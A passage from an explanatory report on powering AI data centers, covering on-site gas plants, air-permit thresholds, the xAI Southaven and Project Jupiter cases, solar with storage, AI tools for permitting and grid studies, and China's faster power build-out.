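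Hade is right that a 40 GW shortage of grid power doesn't prove that anyone can build 40 GW of on-site plants. The order count partly addresses this objection by showing that buyers have committed to the generators, but it doesn't show that they have the permits or electricians to install them. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because Hade mostly discusses full separation from the grid, while the 40 GW forecast includes shared supply.

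Hade's employer, Voltus, has a commercial interest here, as SemiAnalysis does. It pays customers to cut their demand, which is the main alternative to on-site power. The IEA's satellite survey is the closest thing to an independent check, and it found that only about a fifth of projects with planned gas plants had begun work on the ground. A fifth of 75 GW would be 15 GW. Plants with binding orders should be more likely to go ahead than those that are only planned, but 40 GW by 2028 still looks optimistic.

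### How air permits shape the plants

Gas turbines and engines emit carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, which help to form smog. Regulators first calculate a plant's potential to emit, the tons of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full output all year, and compare it mainly with two federal thresholds.

- At 100 tons a year of any pollutant, a plant needs an operating permit that collects all its obligations in one document. The owner can apply up to a year after the plant starts, so this permit seldom delays construction.

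- At 250 tons, the plant needs a major-source review before construction. The developer has to model the effect on local air, install the best available pollution controls and take public comments, which can add years. For combined-cycle plants, this threshold is 100 tons.

If a plant of *P* megawatts emits *r* grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, then

tons per year = *P* × 8,760 × 1,000 × *r* / 907,185,

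where the last number is the grams in a US ton. With good controls, *r* might be 0.1. A 250 MW plant then emits 241 tons, just under the line, and a 1,000 MW plant emits 966 tons.

A gigawatt plant could stay below 250 tons by accepting a binding limit to run only about a quarter of the time. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source. The limit suits a backup plant much better than one that has to power a data center around the clock.

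The threshold is lower in areas with polluted air. It is 50 tons in Chicago and 25 tons in Dallas and Houston. A 26 MW plant with the same emission rate would reach the 25-ton threshold. Developers whose plants exceed the threshold in these areas must also pay for pollution cuts elsewhere in the area. These rules are a strong reason to build far from big cities.

Plants below the thresholds can get permits quickly. Texas, for example, authorized a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in 26 days for a $900 fee. Holbrook and colleagues warn that such a permit doesn't show that the project has a customer, financing or gas.

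Some companies have started work without waiting for a permit. Rives reports in *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision* (2026) that in July 2026 Georgia ordered the power supplier VoltaGrid to stop installing 33 gas generators beside a data center in Covington. A local group had learned of the project from a public notice and photographed the site. The group argues that the gas generators and the data center's 37 diesel generators belong under one major permit, not two minor ones.

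The Environmental Protection Agency plans to drop the federal requirement for public notice of minor permits and let states decide whether to require it. That could speed up approvals, but it would make violations like the one in Covington harder for neighbors to find.

### xAI in Southaven

xAI put its second Memphis data center, Colossus 2, in Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the state line, and the data center's power plant in Mississippi. A company linked to xAI bought an old Duke Energy property in Southaven for the plant in July 2025. This location put Mississippi's regulator in charge of the plant's air permitting, instead of the Tennessee county that had handled Colossus 1. The regulator told xAI that it could run turbines without a permit. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months.

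xAI began installing turbines the next month, according to a lawsuit that the civil rights group NAACP filed in April 2026. The complaint counts at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 MW. It estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, almost seven times the major-source threshold. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives an even higher alleged figure of over 5,000 tons. By the time of the lawsuit, Mississippi's permit board had unanimously approved a permanent plant with 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 GW.

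On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, as Stan reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026). The judge accepted that the state had told xAI its view, but ruled that the court didn't have to follow that view and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources. Federal rules exempt some portable piston engines that stay at a site for less than a year, but not turbines of this size. The court has not yet decided on penalties.

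The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day in penalties for each violation. Over a year, that would total about $45 million if the court counted one violation a day, or about $1.2 billion if it counted each of the 27 turbines separately. The lower sum would hardly deter a company that expects billions of dollars a year from a gigawatt of computing, so an order to shut down the turbines or add pollution controls would matter more.

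xAI certainly got power sooner this way. But its speed depended on a state exemption that a federal court has now rejected, so other developers can't count on doing the same with turbines.

### Project Jupiter

Oracle is the tenant of Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico that will run OpenAI's models. The developers chose on-site gas power, then had trouble with the air permit and the pipeline. The table combines Holbrook and colleagues' account with The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) and later local reports.

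| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The developer applies for air permits for two turbine plants |
| January 2026 | The pipeline company asks FERC for permission to build |
| March 2026 | The state land commissioner refuses the pipeline's route |
| April 2026 | The developer drops the turbines in favor of fuel cells |
| July 2026 | The commissioner refuses the route again |
| August 2026 | The pipeline's start slips from August to February 2027, and a court pauses the air permit |
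| September 2026 | The court lets the permit process resume |
| November 2026 | The developers and the state ask to postpone the permit hearing |

The first design shows how close developers set their emissions caps to the thresholds. One of the two plants could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer proposed to cap its emissions at 248.9 tons. New Mexico's regulator objected that it couldn't enforce a limit so close to the 250-ton threshold, so the developer lowered the cap to 245. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, the developer withdrew both applications.

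Oracle (2026) said that switching to fuel cells would reduce both emissions and water use. The new design would emit about 37 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, 92% less than the turbines. It would still release 10.1 million tons of greenhouse gases, twice as much as the city of Albuquerque (D'Ammassa, 2026, *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*). Fuel cells would largely solve the smog problem that the permit thresholds address, but would leave the climate problem that concerns many opponents.

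Project Jupiter's new design still needed an air permit. In August, the New Mexico Supreme Court paused both the permit process and an emergency authorization to use water from a new well for construction (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico Supreme Court puts Project Jupiter air proceeding, emergency well authorization*). It unanimously lifted the pause on the permit on September 17 (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). In early November, finished buildings still had no power (Gentin, 2026, *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter air quality*).

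The pipeline would be 17.77 miles long (Federal Register, 2026). Its owner, Transwestern, tried to use a simplified federal procedure, but FERC staff protested the request. The land commissioner, an elected official, refused the route because it crosses state land and would bring "no significant benefits" to that land. The pipeline is expected to cost $60 million, while the campus could cost up to $165 billion. News From The States reports that the pipeline also depended on approval of the air permits, so a delay to the permits could also delay the gas.

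Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028, more than two and a half years after the first permit applications. That is much slower than Oracle wanted, but still faster than waiting for grid power in Northern Virginia, which can take up to seven years.

### Solar panels with batteries

An off-grid solar plant needs no gas pipeline and no air permit for its panels, and it avoids the wait for turbines. Since June 2025, Crusoe, a data-center developer, and the battery recycler Redwood Materials have run a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, on 12 MW of solar panels and 63 MWh of used electric-car batteries. Crusoe reported 99.2% availability over seven months, but the site has the grid as backup.

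Solar panels need a lot of land to supply a gigawatt around the clock. If they produce 25% of their rated capacity on average and take up six acres per megawatt, the project needs 4 GW of panels on 24,000 acres, plus more to cover battery losses. By comparison, the whole Project Jupiter campus covers 1,400 acres. Deserts have the space, but a developer may need to buy land from many owners and persuade a county that dislikes solar farms.

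The cost depends mostly on how the data center handles bad weather. If panels cost $1 million per megawatt and batteries cost $200,000 per megawatt-hour, 4 GW of panels and 16 hours of storage would cost $7.2 billion, which is $2.2 billion more than a typical gas plant. If gas costs 3 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, the fuel savings would cover the difference in a little over eight years.

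Three cloudy days with 70% less sun than usual would leave a shortfall of about 50,000 MWh, and batteries to cover it would cost another $10 billion. A data center could instead shut down for those days, which would use up most of the downtime a 99% uptime target allows. Short winter days would still require extra panels.

Solar therefore seems more practical with some gas as backup. The developer would still need a gas plant and fuel, but a plant that runs less than a quarter of the time can much more easily stay under 250 tons a year. The panels could also start supplying power while the developer waits for the pipeline.

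### Gas, workers and lenders

The United States has plenty of gas, but a plant needs a firm contract for delivery to its own site. The Nexus Hubbard campus has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generators but has contracted enough gas for only about 750 MW. In Texas, a developer can build a pipeline within the state without FERC approval. If the pipeline is purely private, however, the developer cannot force landowners to sell, so a single refusal can mean rerouting it.

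The pipeline for Project Jupiter's 2.45 GW of fuel cells could carry about 0.4% of the gas produced in the lower 48 states. At the same rate per gigawatt, 75 GW of plants running at full capacity would use about 12%. Producers could probably raise output to meet that demand over several years, but other customers might pay more for gas in the meantime.

Workers may be harder to find. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that data-center construction will be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. Combined-cycle plants need boilermakers, and the country has only 10,200. Gas-engine plants don't need boilermakers, but they do need electricians, who are also needed to build the data center next door. Building electrical rooms in factories can cut the hours that licensed electricians spend on site by about 85%.

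Financing is difficult for developers without a rich tenant. Lenders want a long-term customer before they commit, and customers want a credible schedule. The developer can't offer that schedule until it has paid deposits on equipment, and it needs the lender's money to pay them. Jigar Shah, a clean-energy investor, said on the Latitude Media podcast that all the major data-center investors refuse to finance off-grid projects. That seems too sweeping, since Microsoft alone signed up for more than 5 GW of on-site power in the first part of 2026. But small companies still have to convince lenders because they don't have Microsoft's balance sheet.

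### Whether everyone else could do it

Shah also calls off-grid data centers selfish because they buy scarce transformers, batteries and turbines, which raises prices for everyone, and contribute nothing to the cost of the shared grid. This objection is strongest for transformers and electricians, because utilities need them just as much, and weaker for gas engines, which few utilities want. The engine maker INNIO plans to raise its capacity from 3.5 GW a year to around 10 GW by 2030, so demand from data centers is adding to the supply of generators as well as using it up.

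Most businesses would find a private plant too expensive even if they could get the equipment. Suppose a plant costs $5 billion per gigawatt and its owner has to recover 10% of that each year. If the plant runs at full output all year, this adds 5.7 cents to each kilowatt-hour, before fuel. For a factory that uses its full power only a quarter of the time, the charge is 23 cents, which is more than US households pay for electricity in total. A data center can bear the expense more easily because it uses power day and night and its chips cost several times as much as the plant. Customers with neither advantage save money by sharing power plants with others who need electricity at different hours, so they still depend on the grid to expand.

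## Whether AI can shorten reviews and grid studies

Most customers can't justify a private power plant, so they depend on utilities, grid operators and public agencies to expand the shared supply. Much of the work these bodies do before construction is reading, writing and calculation, which AI can now do quickly. OpenAI (2026) expects the average approval time for federally reviewed projects to fall "from months to weeks". Curl and colleagues argued that making documents cheaper to produce did little to improve lawsuits, because each side produced more of them. The disagreement is largely about how much of the delay comes from work a computer can do and how much comes from waiting for the right season, a vote or an equipment delivery.

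### How much of the delay is work

Suppose the steps of a process run one after another, and AI does a share *p* of them *s* times faster. Then

new time / old time = (1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*.

The time AI saves on a review or grid study depends more on how much of the process it can do than on how fast it works. If AI can do 30% of the process ten times faster, the whole process takes 73% as long as before. Even infinitely fast AI would only cut that to 70%. If AI can do 80% of the process, the same tenfold speedup cuts the total time to 28% of what it was.

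| Cause of delay | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Document work | Find earlier studies, draft sections, sort comments | Checking the result |
| Engineering computation | Build grid models, run them, propose upgrades | Correcting bad data, and developers' decisions between rounds |
| Consent | Find routes with fewer opponents, prepare offers | Persuading people who are free to refuse |
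| Comment periods | Summarize and group the comments | The period itself, unless the rules change |
| Field surveys | Identify species in photographs and recordings | Waiting for the right season |
| Litigation | Research the law and draft briefs | The court's schedule |
| Construction | Plan crews and deliveries | Making and assembling the equipment |

Campbell and colleagues list the causes of delays in MISO after developers sign a connection agreement, using MISO's own breakdown. Transmission owners cause about 40% of the delays, regulation 18%, problems with power-sales contracts 11% and supply chains 8%. Even if AI eliminated every regulatory delay, about 82% of the delays would remain. But the breakdown leaves out the grid study, where computation takes up much more of the time.

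### A gas plant that takes 66 months

Consider a hypothetical gas plant that needs a 24-month grid study, 18 months of permits, a turbine that takes 48 months to arrive and 18 months of construction. If the developer starts the study, the permits and the turbine order on the same day, the plant takes

max(24, 18, 48) + 18 = 66 months.

If AI shortened the grid study and permitting by 90%, to 2.4 and 1.8 months respectively, the plant would still take 66 months, because the turbine would not arrive any sooner.

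A cautious developer might order the turbine only after getting both approvals. The plant then takes 24 + 48 + 18 = 90 months, and the same cut reduces this to 2.4 + 48 + 18 = 68.4 months. The table adds a plant whose equipment arrives in 12 months.

| Equipment wait | When the developer orders | Total now | Total after the 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 months | At the start | 66 months | 66 months |
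| 48 months | After approval | 90 months | 68.4 months |
| 12 months | At the start | 42 months | 30 months |
| 12 months | After approval | 54 months | 32.4 months |

Faster approvals help developers most when they can't afford to risk a deposit on a turbine they may never be allowed to install. Waiting for approval now adds 24 months to such a developer's project, and a 90% cut would reduce that to 2.4 months. A large utility such as AEP, which has already secured its turbines, would gain much less.

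Faster approvals would also save more time if the turbine shortage eased. For a developer that orders equipment at the start, the 90% cut saves nothing when delivery takes four years, but it saves a year when delivery takes one. Solar farms and batteries are already closer to the one-year case. However, the 90% cut is an assumption, and trials so far have achieved cuts that large only in single steps.

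### The federal government's permitting tools

The Energy Department started PermitAI in 2023 with its Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The project began by collecting public documents from past environmental reviews, which agencies had kept in separate and often unsearchable files. The collection now holds more than 140,000 documents, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). An official who needs to know how other agencies assessed a power line's effect on eagles can search the collection instead of calling colleagues.

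The White House has pushed agencies to use such tools. *President Trump Brings Permitting Technology Into the 21st Century for Government Efficiency* (2025) says that a presidential memorandum of April 2025 directed them to make "maximum use of technology" in reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality released its *Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025) on May 30. The Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *First Look at CEQ’s Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's common data standards, automated workflows and scale on which agencies can rate their own progress. Common standards could save a lot of time when several agencies review one project and each keeps its own records.

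In the White House's *Trump Administration Launches Permitting Technology Action Plan* (2025), an official promised tools that would bring results "in weeks or months". A year later, the laboratory still described the drafting agents' "potential" to speed up work. Staff cuts may have offset some of the benefit, but Route Fifty's *How a national lab is using data and AI* (2025) reported that the effect of the cuts on permitting was not yet clear.

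The measured savings come from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI*, a presentation by the team that built the tools.

| Tool | Task | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA | Finding and questioning past reviews | About 50% of research effort |
| CommentNEPA | Separating public comments into distinct concerns and sorting them | 94% of the time, on average |
| WriteNEPA | Drafting sections of a review | Up to about 15% of drafting time |

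The first two figures are based on feedback from beta tests, which is weaker evidence than a timed comparison by an outside group. The comment figure is still believable because software can sort text far faster than people can. The laboratory says that in more than ten real cases from four agencies, CommentNEPA handled more than 2,500 comments an hour and grouped them much as experts did.

But agencies must still answer the comments after sorting them. If an agency spends 100 hours sorting comments and 900 hours writing replies, cutting the sorting time by 94% reduces the total by 9.4%.

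In an April 2024 trial of an earlier version of CommentNEPA, a language model had to find and classify the comments in one step, and it marked them inconsistently. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory then split the work into separate steps for summarizing each letter, extracting the concerns with supporting quotations, and assigning each concern to a category. CommentNEPA also stores the model's input and output at each step, so an official can trace a summary back to the original letter.

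### How well AI agents draft impact statements

Language models have improved quickly at this work. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024) tested models on questions about impact statements and found that they did best when given the relevant passage. They had trouble with long documents and regulatory reasoning.

*DraftNEPABench*, by Acharya, Lakha and colleagues, tested AI agents on a harder task. The agents received the reference documents for 102 sections of published impact statements and had to find the relevant facts and write the sections. Nineteen specialists wrote the instructions and grading criteria. Each agent drafted every section five times, and three AI models graded the drafts from 1 to 5, where 3 means partially correct and 5 fully correct. Specialists also graded drafts of 25 sections.

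| Agent | Accuracy | Clarity | Overall | Specialists' grade | Minutes per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 3.47 | 4.54 | 3.75 | 4.10 | 12 |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 2.92 | 4.20 | 3.27 | 3.19 | 8 |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | 2.62 | 3.90 | 2.90 | 3.43 | 14 |

The drafts were better written than they were informative, which makes them harder to review because errors in fluent prose are hard to spot. The specialists' grades probably overstate the agents' usual performance, since the AI graders had first picked the best of each agent's five drafts. On the other hand, the agents ran on 2025 models, and Acharya and colleagues note that all three companies have since released better ones. The agents also did about as well on sections that specialists considered laborious as on simple ones.

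OpenAI, which helped to design the test, reports that the specialists thought agents could save one to five hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of drafting time. The saving is small even though an agent produces a draft in about ten minutes, probably because a specialist still has to check the draft against the sources. More accurate agents would need less checking, so the 15% figure may already be out of date.

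If five hours is 15% of the work, a subsection takes about 33 hours. A long impact statement with 300 subsections would then need roughly 10,000 hours of drafting, or a year's work for five people. A 15% saving would shorten that year by less than two months, which is less than 5% of the median review time of 3.5 years.

The test also starts after people have done much of the work, such as counting birds, modeling groundwater and writing the reports that the agents read. OpenAI acknowledges that the tasks lacked the ambiguity and discretion of real permitting decisions.

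Making decisions from evidence may be harder for AI than drafting. *WuYu-EnvLE-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 2,521 items drawn from Chinese environmental enforcement. Medium-sized models performed nearly as well as the best models on structured tasks, but larger models did not reliably reason better from the evidence. Enforcement differs from permitting, although both require deciding what a set of documents proves.

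Agencies could save time without AI by relying more on earlier reviews. A "tiered" review builds on a broader study of the same region or technology instead of starting again. The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA insights* (2026) found that tiered impact statements for low-carbon projects took less time than standard ones, but only about 12% of the full reviews and assessments it examined were tiered or served as the broader study. A searchable collection could help officials find earlier studies they can use.

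### Automated grid studies at MISO and SPP

Grid studies are better suited to automation because much of the work is calculation. MISO's engineers used to assemble the grid model by hand, run it, add upgrades wherever a line overloaded and run it again until no problems remained. MISO now uses SUGAR, a program from Pearl Street Technologies, for the first phase of its studies. SUGAR builds the models, calculates the flows and selects upgrades according to MISO's published rules. It is more like conventional engineering software than a chatbot, so its success is evidence for automation in general more than for recent advances in AI.

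| Task | Before | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| MISO: repeating a finished study | Nearly two years | 10 days |
| MISO: first phase for the 2023 group | More than two years | About 90 days |
| SPP: building the base models | 12 weeks | 2 weeks |
| SPP: taking in one application | 10 hours | 5 hours |

The 10-day figure comes from a letter by FERC commissioner David Rosner, quoted in pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025). Rosner described the results as "largely similar" to those of the manual study. The other figures come from Campbell and colleagues, who rely on the grid operators' schedules and presentations. None of these sources sells the software, so they are more credible than a vendor, but MISO and SPP chose the software and have an interest in its success.

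MISO also compared the program's output with its own earlier analysis. A question-and-answer document from the Energy Systems Integration Group, ESIG (2025), reports a 99.2% match, and RTO Insider's *MISO* (2025) reports that MISO considers the program an effective alternative to its old simulations. With a 99.2% match, eight of every 1,000 results would differ. Those differences might be too small to matter, but even one could add or remove a $60 million upgrade.

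The 90-day result is a better guide to normal use than the 10-day result, which came from repeating a finished study. Repeating a study is easier than doing a new one because the data are already clean and the engineers know what answer to expect. The comparison with earlier groups is still imperfect, because the 2023 group had 351 requests, fewer than half of the 778 in the 2022 group, and larger groups are harder to model.

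The later phases have not sped up as much. MISO postponed its study schedule every month in the first half of 2026. S&P Global reports that MISO aims to complete the whole process in one year by the 2028 cycle, compared with the usual three to four years.

Developers worry that the quick first phase only postpones the delay. They must decide after that phase whether to stay and risk a larger penalty, but the cost estimates are rough and the line owners may not have reviewed them fully. If the later estimates are much higher, more projects will withdraw and MISO will have to repeat the work. Campbell and colleagues write that automation cannot by itself fix the causes of restudies, which include withdrawals and a lack of grid capacity.

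However, faster restudies do less damage. In the earlier example of four developers sharing a substation, the three restudies took a year and a half. At 10 days each, they would have taken a month, plus whatever time the developers needed to decide.

Fast software could also keep weak projects out of the queue. MISO gives applicants its models, and Pearl Street offers to help them run their own studies. A developer that can estimate upgrade costs itself has less need to file requests at several sites to find the cheapest. This could be more useful than speeding up the official study, because it would reduce the number of withdrawals.

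The most encouraging result is from SPP, which announced in September 2025 that it had cleared its backlog. Since 2022 it has studied 1,652 projects with a combined capacity of 340 GW, about six times the region's peak demand. SPP gives new software much of the credit, but postponing new applications while it caught up also helped.

The next improvement at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP) depends mainly on a rule change. SPP expects the time from the close of applications to a signed agreement to fall from at least 12 months to 180 days, because it will plan large lines in advance and study only local upgrades for each project.

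### Google's software at PJM

In April 2025, PJM (2025) announced a collaboration with Google and Tapestry, a grid-software project of Google's parent company. Their first tool, HyperQ, checks whether an application to connect a power plant is complete. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports that HyperQ can analyze applications of up to 6,000 pages in minutes, while the same checks normally take weeks.

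PJM (2026) said it was using HyperQ on the first group of applications since it reopened its queue. That group had 811 requests, and PJM had 91 days to review them. By August it had accepted 715. PJM seems to have finished roughly on time, but it is unclear from this how long the review would have taken without HyperQ.

Even if HyperQ eliminated the 91-day review, a two-year connection process would shrink by only an eighth. A study that Google and Tapestry commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte estimates that faster energy construction in PJM's region would be worth about $21 billion a year, but that figure doesn't show that the software speeds up construction.

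PJM has used its own software to automate other steps, including drafting connection agreements and dividing upgrade costs. But faster studies would not help the roughly 50 GW of projects that have already signed agreements and are not fully in service.

### Seasons, court schedules and votes

Federal rules that applied until 2025 required agencies to allow at least 45 days for public comments on a draft impact statement, which is less than 4% of a 3.5-year review. Agencies can also remove this wait without any technology. Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI* reports that the Bureau of Land Management has stopped taking public comments on certain drafts, ending a 46-year practice. This saves time but gives up what the agency could learn from comments, which often lead to changes in a project.

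Field surveys take longer, and AI can do only part of the work. Software can identify birds from recordings or search drone photographs for nests, so a biologist can cover more ground in a day. But if a rare plant flowers only in May, a developer that misses the flowering must wait a year to survey it. AI could help most by showing developers early which surveys they will need.

Lawyers can use AI to prepare a case faster, but judges decide when to hear it. Court procedure probably affects the length of a case more than AI does. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* describes a Senate proposal to send more challenges straight to the appeals courts, which would skip a stage of litigation. Lawyers told Law360 that even this might not make cases much faster.

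The wait for consent is the hardest of these delays to shorten with AI. New Mexico's land commissioner twice refused the pipeline route for Project Jupiter, and Maine's voters tried to stop a power line after construction had begun. Better documents would not have removed their reasons for objecting.

### Invented citations and responsibility for decisions

Language models sometimes cite studies that do not exist, and such citations have reached official documents. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the Department of Health and Human Services had based its teen pregnancy policy on nonexistent sources, and presents the case as AI fabrication. Bhattacharya's *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (2026) describes five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or semi-official documents.

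Contractors can introduce the same errors. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained invented references. Private consultants write many impact statements, so an agency has to check their use of AI as well as its own.

Software can catch a reference to a nonexistent study by looking it up. Errors are harder to catch when the draft misinterprets a real study or cites a survey of the wrong valley. A specialist has to read the source to find them, which is the work the agency hoped to save.

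Courts may also object to how an agency used AI, even if its facts are correct. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn judges could overturn rules that agencies wrote with AI's help. If no official can explain why a review left something out, the agency will find it harder to claim the deference that the Supreme Court's 2025 railway ruling gives it.

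Under the 2026 permitting act, a permit stays in force while the agency corrects a flawed review, so an invented citation is now less likely to stop construction. The change also gives agencies less reason to check their drafts carefully, because a mistake does less harm to the project.

Accountability is simpler for grid studies. If the software shows that a line can carry a new plant's output, an engineer can check the result by running the same case in a different program and comparing the flows. Campbell and colleagues want grid operators to make their automated results reproducible, so that developers can check them before risking more money. Someone still has to take responsibility for the assumptions, such as which other plants will be running.

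### Objectors and speculative developers have AI too

An opponent can use a language model to read a 1,700-page impact statement overnight and write detailed comments on every chapter. Suppose an agency receives 500 distinct comments and spends four hours answering each, for a total of 2,000 hours. If AI cuts the time per answer to one hour, the total falls to 500 hours. But if opponents use AI to submit 2,000 distinct comments, the total rises to 2,000 hours again. Copies of the same letter would not have this effect, because software can group them and the agency can answer them once.

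The permitting act gives opponents a new reason to comment on everything, because only those who commented can now sue. AI lets even a small group without a lawyer write those comments at little cost.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building tools for the public as well as for officials, including EngageNEPA, a website that gathers notices of hearings and comment periods so that tribes and other residents can find them more easily. In Covington, Georgia, a local group discovered unapproved gas generators after reading a public notice, and software that monitors such notices could lead to more such discoveries. Some would delay projects for good reason, while others might save time by bringing out objections before construction starts.

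AI also makes it easier to apply. The laboratory plans to help companies prepare permit documents faster, and a developer could use similar software to produce dozens of grid applications. When a place in the queue cost almost nothing, the paperwork deterred some weak projects. Grid operators now deter them more by requiring money and land. PJM's newest fast track, for example, requires a non-refundable study deposit of $500,000, which AI does not reduce. Easily produced applications are therefore a bigger threat to agencies and counties that charge low fees than to the large grid operators.

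### Avoiding conflict and speeding up factories

AI might save more time by helping developers choose projects that fewer people oppose. The law firm Saul Ewing (2025) describes private tools that search public comments for any concern that an agency had considered minor but that "comes up over and over again". A developer that learned of such a concern early could change the design before the formal review.

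If the developers of the SunZia power line had used a program to compare thousands of routes in 2006, they might have avoided the missile range from the start and not needed the second federal review. But a route that avoids one opponent can bring a project closer to another, such as the tribes that sued over the San Pedro Valley, and software cannot decide whose objection should count for more.

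AI could also help with negotiation. Suppose a pipeline company needs agreements with 200 landowners and cannot force any of them to sell. If each has an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all agree is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If better offers raise each landowner's chance to 99.9%, the chance that all agree rises to 82%. AI could prepare all 200 offers at once, each fitted to the owner's land and concerns. But landowners could also use AI to work out how much the company would lose by going around them, and hold out for that amount.

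States that disagree over how to split the cost of a transmission line would face a similar problem, because each could use AI either to calculate a fair share or to argue more convincingly that its own benefits are small.

If factories cut the turbine's delivery time by a quarter, from 48 months to 36, the 66-month gas plant project would be a year shorter, whereas cutting the time for the study and permits by 90% would not shorten it at all. AI could help factories schedule machines, inspect X-rays of turbine blades and prepare the custom drawings that each large transformer needs. The physical work would be slower to change, because metal has to cool, coils have to dry and new coil winders need years of training.

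## How fast other countries and earlier generations added power

The years a power project spends waiting for approval vary between countries and decades, whereas manufacturing steps such as cooling metal and drying coils take the same time everywhere. These differences help show whether today's delays are inherent in large projects or a choice that a society can change. China now builds much faster than the United States. The United States, France and Germany have each built quickly at some point since 1950, though the burden always fell on someone, whether taxpayers, neighbors or customers.

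### China's additions in 2025

China added 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind in 2025, according to official figures reported by pv magazine (*China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025*, 2026). The United States added 53 GW of utility-scale plants and storage of every kind, its largest total since 2002 (U.S. Energy Information Administration, *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, 2026). By these figures, China added capacity eight times as fast, but rated capacity exaggerates the gap. The table compares added capacity with the change in output. The output data come from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the energy research group Ember. The coal capacity figures come from *Built to peak* (Qin, Shearer and Schaepe, 2026) for China and Electrek (2026) for the United States.

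| 2025 | China, capacity | China, output | US, capacity | US, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | +315 GW | +336 TWh | +27 GW | +85 TWh |
| Wind | +119 GW | +138 TWh | +6 GW | +13 TWh |
| Coal | +78 GW | −71 TWh | −4 GW | +85 TWh |

China's coal figure counts new plants without subtracting closures, and the US solar capacity leaves out rooftop panels.

China's new wind and solar generated about five times as much electricity as new wind and solar in the United States. But China also uses more than twice as much electricity, so its lead was about two to one relative to demand. The new output equaled 4.5% of demand in China and 2.1% in the United States.

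A single year's output slightly understates what the new plants will produce, because those that opened in December had hardly run. Chinese solar farms produced about 13% of their rated capacity on average in 2025, and wind farms about 22%. At those rates, the year's additions will supply

315 × 0.13 + 119 × 0.22 ≈ 67 GW

on average. That is about a sixth of their rated capacity, but still more than all the world's data centers used in 2025.

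China added 111 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, less than half as much as a year earlier, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). The main cause of the drop was a change in how producers are paid. Øvrebø explains in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* (2026) that new rules make wind and solar producers sell on the open market, at far lower prices than before. Developers rushed to finish projects before the rules took effect in June 2025, which contributed to that year's record. China's approvals did not suddenly slow in 2026, which suggests that guaranteed prices mattered as much to the boom as fast permits did.

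Meanwhile, the United States has been speeding up. Lewis (2026, *EIA*) reports a federal projection of about 83 GW of new renewable plants and storage in the 12 months from autumn 2026.

### How China builds quickly

China's central planners choose long power lines together with the plants that will supply them and the customers they will serve. Two state-owned companies then build and run nearly all of the lines. S&P Global reports that China opened four ultra-high-voltage lines in 2025, bringing the total to 46, and can now move 370 GW between provinces.

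The longest of these lines runs about 2,000 miles from Xinjiang, in the far west, to the eastern province of Anhui, and carries up to 12 GW. Construction began in January 2016, and the line was in full service less than four years later, in 2019. SunZia's 550 miles took about three years to build, so Chinese crews are faster, but the larger difference is the 17 years SunZia's developers spent before construction. New Mexico's independent commission turned SunZia down during that time. A Chinese province can bargain over the price of the power, but it has no such commission that can reject a line the central government wants.

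In Roytburg (2025), *AI experts return from China stunned*, the electricity analyst David Fishman says that China's government also funds favored industries before the demand exists and accepts that some projects will fail, while American investors usually want their money back within three to five years. He puts China's reserve margin at 80 to 100%, compared with about 15% in a typical US region.

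That margin did not prevent power shortages in 2021 and 2022, which Qin and colleagues attribute mainly to inflexible plants and lines rather than too little capacity. Officials responded by approving many new coal plants in 2022 and 2023, and many of them opened in 2025. Two or three years from approval to operation is fast for a large coal plant. But by the time they opened, wind and solar were covering 94% of the growth in demand, and coal plants were producing less than the year before.

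Chinese developers seldom wait for solar panels, because the country's factories can make roughly twice as many as the world installs. Local governments subsidized much of that excess capacity, and many manufacturers now lose money. Western turbine makers are expanding slowly to avoid the same outcome.

People in the way of a project in China can do little to stop it. Local governments can take farmland for public works and largely set the compensation themselves, and courts answer to the Communist Party. *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a post on the opinion blog Tech Trenches, adds that because the system cannot block national projects, it cannot block useless ones either.

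### Idle plants, wasted power and displaced residents

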